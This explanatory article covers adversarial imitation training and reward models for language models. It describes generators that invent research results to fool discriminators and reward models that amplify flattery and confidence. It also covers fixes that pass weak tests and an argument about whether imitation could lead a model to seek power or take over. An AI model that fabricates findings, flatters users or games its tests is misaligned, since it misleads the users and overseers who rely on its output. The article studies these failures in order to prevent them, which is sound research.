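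Comparisons don't impose that limit. Someone who couldn't write a good sonnet may still be able to pick the better of two, and a reward model trained on these choices can lead the generator to write better sonnets than the rater could. The generator is then limited by what raters can judge, but it can still fall far short of that, as the generator trained only on the preference judge did in VARL's story experiment.

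A verifier also lets a model become more accurate than its demonstrations, because it rewards correct answers that nobody demonstrated. The Countdown experiments with RARO and RAL can't show this, because all their demonstrations were correct, so no model could be more accurate than them.

### Why a convincing answer can be false

Like RAL's abstract on kidney injury, another of its generated abstracts reports results that the generator didn't have. The test title is about finding transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, to restore aged stem cells in bone marrow. The real abstract proposes a search for these proteins, while the generated one reports that the team has already found one, Zfp335, and has preliminary data suggesting that it is defective in aged cells. All five model evaluators and most of the human experts took the generated abstract for the real one.

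Adversarial training can reward a generator for inventing results. Suppose that 60% of real abstracts report preliminary results and a cautious generator's abstracts never do. The best possible discriminator scores abstracts without results at $0.4/(0.4+1)\approx0.29$ and abstracts with results at 1. The generator can therefore raise its score by making results up, and to match the real abstracts perfectly it would have to do so 60% of the time. Bou and colleagues saw this effect develop during training, as the generator began to base its hypotheses on purported findings and its reasoning became less tentative.

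If the prompt contained the real results, as Bou and colleagues propose, the discriminator could learn to detect invented ones.

Some faults are hard to detect even with a complete prompt. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the example of a system that is asked to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with small changes. The system needs only one picture to copy, but a discriminator or a human rater may have to search through all existing pictures to detect the copy. Developers could help the rater by explaining how the system made the picture. They can't give a discriminator this information, because a record of the system's internal workings would reveal which picture the system made.

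Preference reward models have well-known biases toward long answers, answers that agree with the user, and a confident tone. Raters who can't check a claim have to rely on cues like these, and optimization can turn a slight bias into something the model does in almost every answer. For example, if two answers are equally accurate and raters choose the more confident one 60% of the time, their scores differ by 0.405. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.04$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the confident answer by $e^{0.405/0.04}$, or roughly 25,000.

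A co-trained discriminator pushes the generator toward the demonstrators' mix of confident and tentative answers. This prevents a slight bias from growing, but the generator also learns to reproduce the demonstrators' errors. It also copies the confident tone of expert demonstrators, which is misleading when its answers are less reliable than theirs.

### When the generator can't do what the demonstrator does

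In another of Christiano's examples, a person stacks blocks quickly, and the tower falls 1% of the time. A less skilled machine always fails when it stacks quickly, but it could build a tower that stands by working slowly. The person never works slowly, so the best possible discriminator gives a slow tower a score of 0. If the machine always stacks quickly, its collapsed towers score $0.01/(0.01+1)\approx0.01$. Training therefore favors the collapsed towers, although any rater would prefer the one that stands.

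A small language model can be in the same position. If a larger model answers obscure questions directly and almost always correctly, its demonstrations never contain "I don't know". A confident wrong answer from the smaller model then resembles the demonstrations more closely than "I don't know" does.

Christiano's early post *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the demonstrator should adapt too. The person and the machine both perform the task, and a discriminator predicts which of them produced each result. Training rewards the machine for passing as the person. The person tries to pass as the machine while still always completing the task. In the block example, the person would start to stack slowly, so the machine could copy a method that works for it.

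Adversarial training can succeed only if the person and the machine share some way of doing the task. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, both can cross a room, but a discriminator will always be able to tell them apart. The discriminator must also be able to recognize failure, or the machine could pass as the person without doing the task.

Much of the cost is human labor. To limit this, the post suggests that the finished system call in a person only occasionally. That person would choose an action without seeing the system's choice, and the discriminator would then guess which action was the person's.

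The demonstrator also has to understand what the discriminator rewards, which is difficult with current ones. RARO's discriminator writes out its reasons, but Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a short, stable set of standards from them. The discriminator could also favor very different answers at different points in training, so a demonstrator who adapted to its standards might find that they had since changed. Cai and colleagues suggest distilling the discriminator into a simpler model with an explicit list of criteria. PARED's discriminator is much easier to inspect because it has only 44 weights, but it measures only a few features.

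Another reply to Christiano's worry is that some differences do little harm even if the generator can't remove them. Suppose every generated answer has a telltale feature that appears in one demonstration in 1,000 and is unrelated to anything else in the answer. The feature lowers an ideal discriminator's log-odds for every generated answer by $\log 1000\approx6.9$. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so this penalty cancels and the other differences can still guide training. But a real discriminator may never learn those other differences, because the telltale feature alone makes it almost perfectly accurate. Developers who know what the feature is can hide it from the discriminator, as VARL and PARED do. This reply doesn't solve the block problem, where the undesirable answer resembles the demonstrations more closely than the desirable one.

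Christiano also saw a safety benefit in imitation. In the proposed game, training does not reward the machine for its effects on the world. A person is very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so a discriminator that can recognize catastrophic consequences would classify behavior that leads to them as the machine's.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a related argument about advanced models that learn to imitate people by supervised learning. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that took control and then let humanity die out would be imitating people very poorly. They also answer several objections. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that good prediction may require a goal-directed process inside the model to decide what to think about, and that this process might seek power to improve its predictions. Cohen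 and Hutter reply that such a process would have seen its choices affect only the computation it is part of, so the simplest explanation of its experience would give it no reason to expect influence over the outside world.

The argument applies only partly to adversarial training. Supervised learning fits the demonstrations directly, while adversarial training maximizes a learned score, and a generator can exploit errors in that score. Cohen and Hutter's claim also covers only extinction, so a model could satisfy it and still invent research results, since people sometimes do that.

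### Learning from demonstrations without a discriminator

Some methods contrast demonstrations with generated answers but don't train a separate discriminator. GSIL relies on the one case in which a frozen discriminator leads to an exact match, where the best new generator equals the old one multiplied by the discriminator's odds. The ratio of the new generator's probability to the old one's can therefore take the place of those odds. GSIL defines the score of an answer as

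$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}+\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ adjusts the weight on demonstrations. In its standard version, it trains the generator with the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GSIL}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_d)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x,y_g))\big).$$

The generated answers come from the old generator, so developers can sample them all in advance. Training then needs no reinforcement learning.

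Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an earlier method from 2024, uses only the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_d)-s(x,y_g)\big).$$

This is the direct preference optimization loss, with the demonstration as the preferred answer. After each round, the newly trained generator generates the answers for the next round.

SPIN's loss can fall even while the demonstrations become less likely. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, suppose that training lowers a demonstration's log-probability by 2 and a generated answer's by 6. The gap is 4, so SPIN's loss is only 0.02, but GSIL's is 2.13, almost all of it from the demonstration. Xiao and colleagues saw demonstrations become less likely during SPIN training and more likely with GSIL. They compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter model:

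| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K), % | Programming (HumanEval), % | Conversation (MT-Bench), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.1 | 26.8 | 6.25 |
| SPIN | 28.6 | 31.7 | 6.47 |
| GSIL, one round | 31.8 | 36.6 | 6.89 |
| GSIL, three rounds | 30.5 | 42.2 | 6.97 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so GSIL's lead over SPIN after one round is eight problems. GSIL also did better than direct preference optimization, which used the dataset's preference labels. However, GSIL's demonstrations were the preferred answers from that dataset, so it benefited from the labels indirectly.

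More rounds of training can make the generator worse. When Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN on another 7-billion-parameter model, its conversation score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round and fell to 3.29 in the second. In RARO's poetry experiment, the smallest model scored 48.6 after one round of direct preference optimization, 10.3 after two and 29.3 after three. Developers should therefore test the generator after every round and keep the best version.

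Zeng and colleagues' method, published in March 2025, comes closer to full adversarial training. It still trains a separate reward model, but alternates between training that model and the generator only a few times instead of updating both at every step. After two rounds of training on conversations, the generator's score rose from 5.37 to 6.60.

The reward model also learned something about human preferences without any comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer picks the better of two answers, its average accuracy rose from 56% to 70%. But accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about the same as guessing. This may be because the demonstrations were ordinary helpful conversations, which seldom show when to refuse. Before reusing such a reward model, developers should test it separately on each kind of judgment it will make.

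These simpler methods are likely to be enough if the generator is already competent and its stored answers still contain the mistakes it makes now. SODA's results support this for chat, where training on one fixed set of answers did about as well as GAD. The simpler methods are less suitable if the generator has to discover reasoning that the demonstrations leave out. On DeepMath, RARO did far better than iterative direct preference optimization, although part of the difference may come from the baseline's starting model, which supervised fine-tuning had taught to answer directly.

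A developer can check whether stored answers are out of date by training a small classifier to tell them apart from new ones. If the classifier does this easily, the generator has changed, and another round with new answers may help. If new rounds keep helping but the gains disappear each time the generator changes, full co-training is worth the extra effort.

### Three worked choices

**A house writing style.** An organization has 20,000 documents in its house style and wants a model to write new ones. These documents serve as demonstrations, and they vary in tone and structure in ways that training on a single quality score could suppress. The developers should first write a brief for each document, listing the facts it uses, and run supervised fine-tuning on the briefs and documents. If the model's documents can still be told apart from the originals, the developers can add a co-trained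 discriminator that reads both the brief and the document. RAL produced much more convincing grant abstracts than supervised fine-tuning did with about the same number of examples.

To check this choice, editors can try to pick the real document in each of 400 pairs, where the supervised model wrote the other document from the same brief. If they do no better than guessing, which would give 50% with a margin of error of about 5 points, the discriminator is unnecessary. If they can tell the documents apart but would rather publish the model's versions, the organization wants something better than its existing style, and comparisons are the right feedback. The developers should also count statements that the brief doesn't support, and return to the supervised model if adversarial training makes such statements more common.

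For **a more helpful chat assistant**, human comparisons are usually the best choice, with regular updates to the reward model, because helpfulness depends on what users want and the aim is to improve on the answers that developers can already collect. Raters need sources to check claims. Their comparisons should include answers of similar length and prompts in which the user is mistaken, so that the reward model is less likely to learn that longer or more agreeable answers are better.

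Preference comparisons are the better choice only when there are no demonstrations much better than the assistant's own answers. Raters can test this by comparing those answers with the best available demonstrations, whether from experts or a stronger model. If raters prefer the demonstrations 80% of the time, imitation can still improve the assistant a lot, and SODA or GAD is a better place to start. As that rate approaches 50%, even exact imitation would improve the assistant little, and the developers should switch to comparisons.

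When a model is being trained to fix code that has tests, the reward should come from the tests, because they directly measure whether the program works and take little compute to run. In VARL's bug-fixing experiment, adding a discriminator improved the style of the fixes but not their accuracy, so a team that cares only whether the code works doesn't need one.

The team should run each fix against a second set of tests that training never used, and ask programmers whether they would accept the fixes that pass. If the programmers reject many of them as needless rewrites, the team should multiply the test result by the score of a discriminator trained on human fixes. If many fixes pass the training tests but fail the second set, the training tests are too weak, and the team should improve them before adding a discriminator, because a discriminator isn't a reliable check of whether a program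 is correct.
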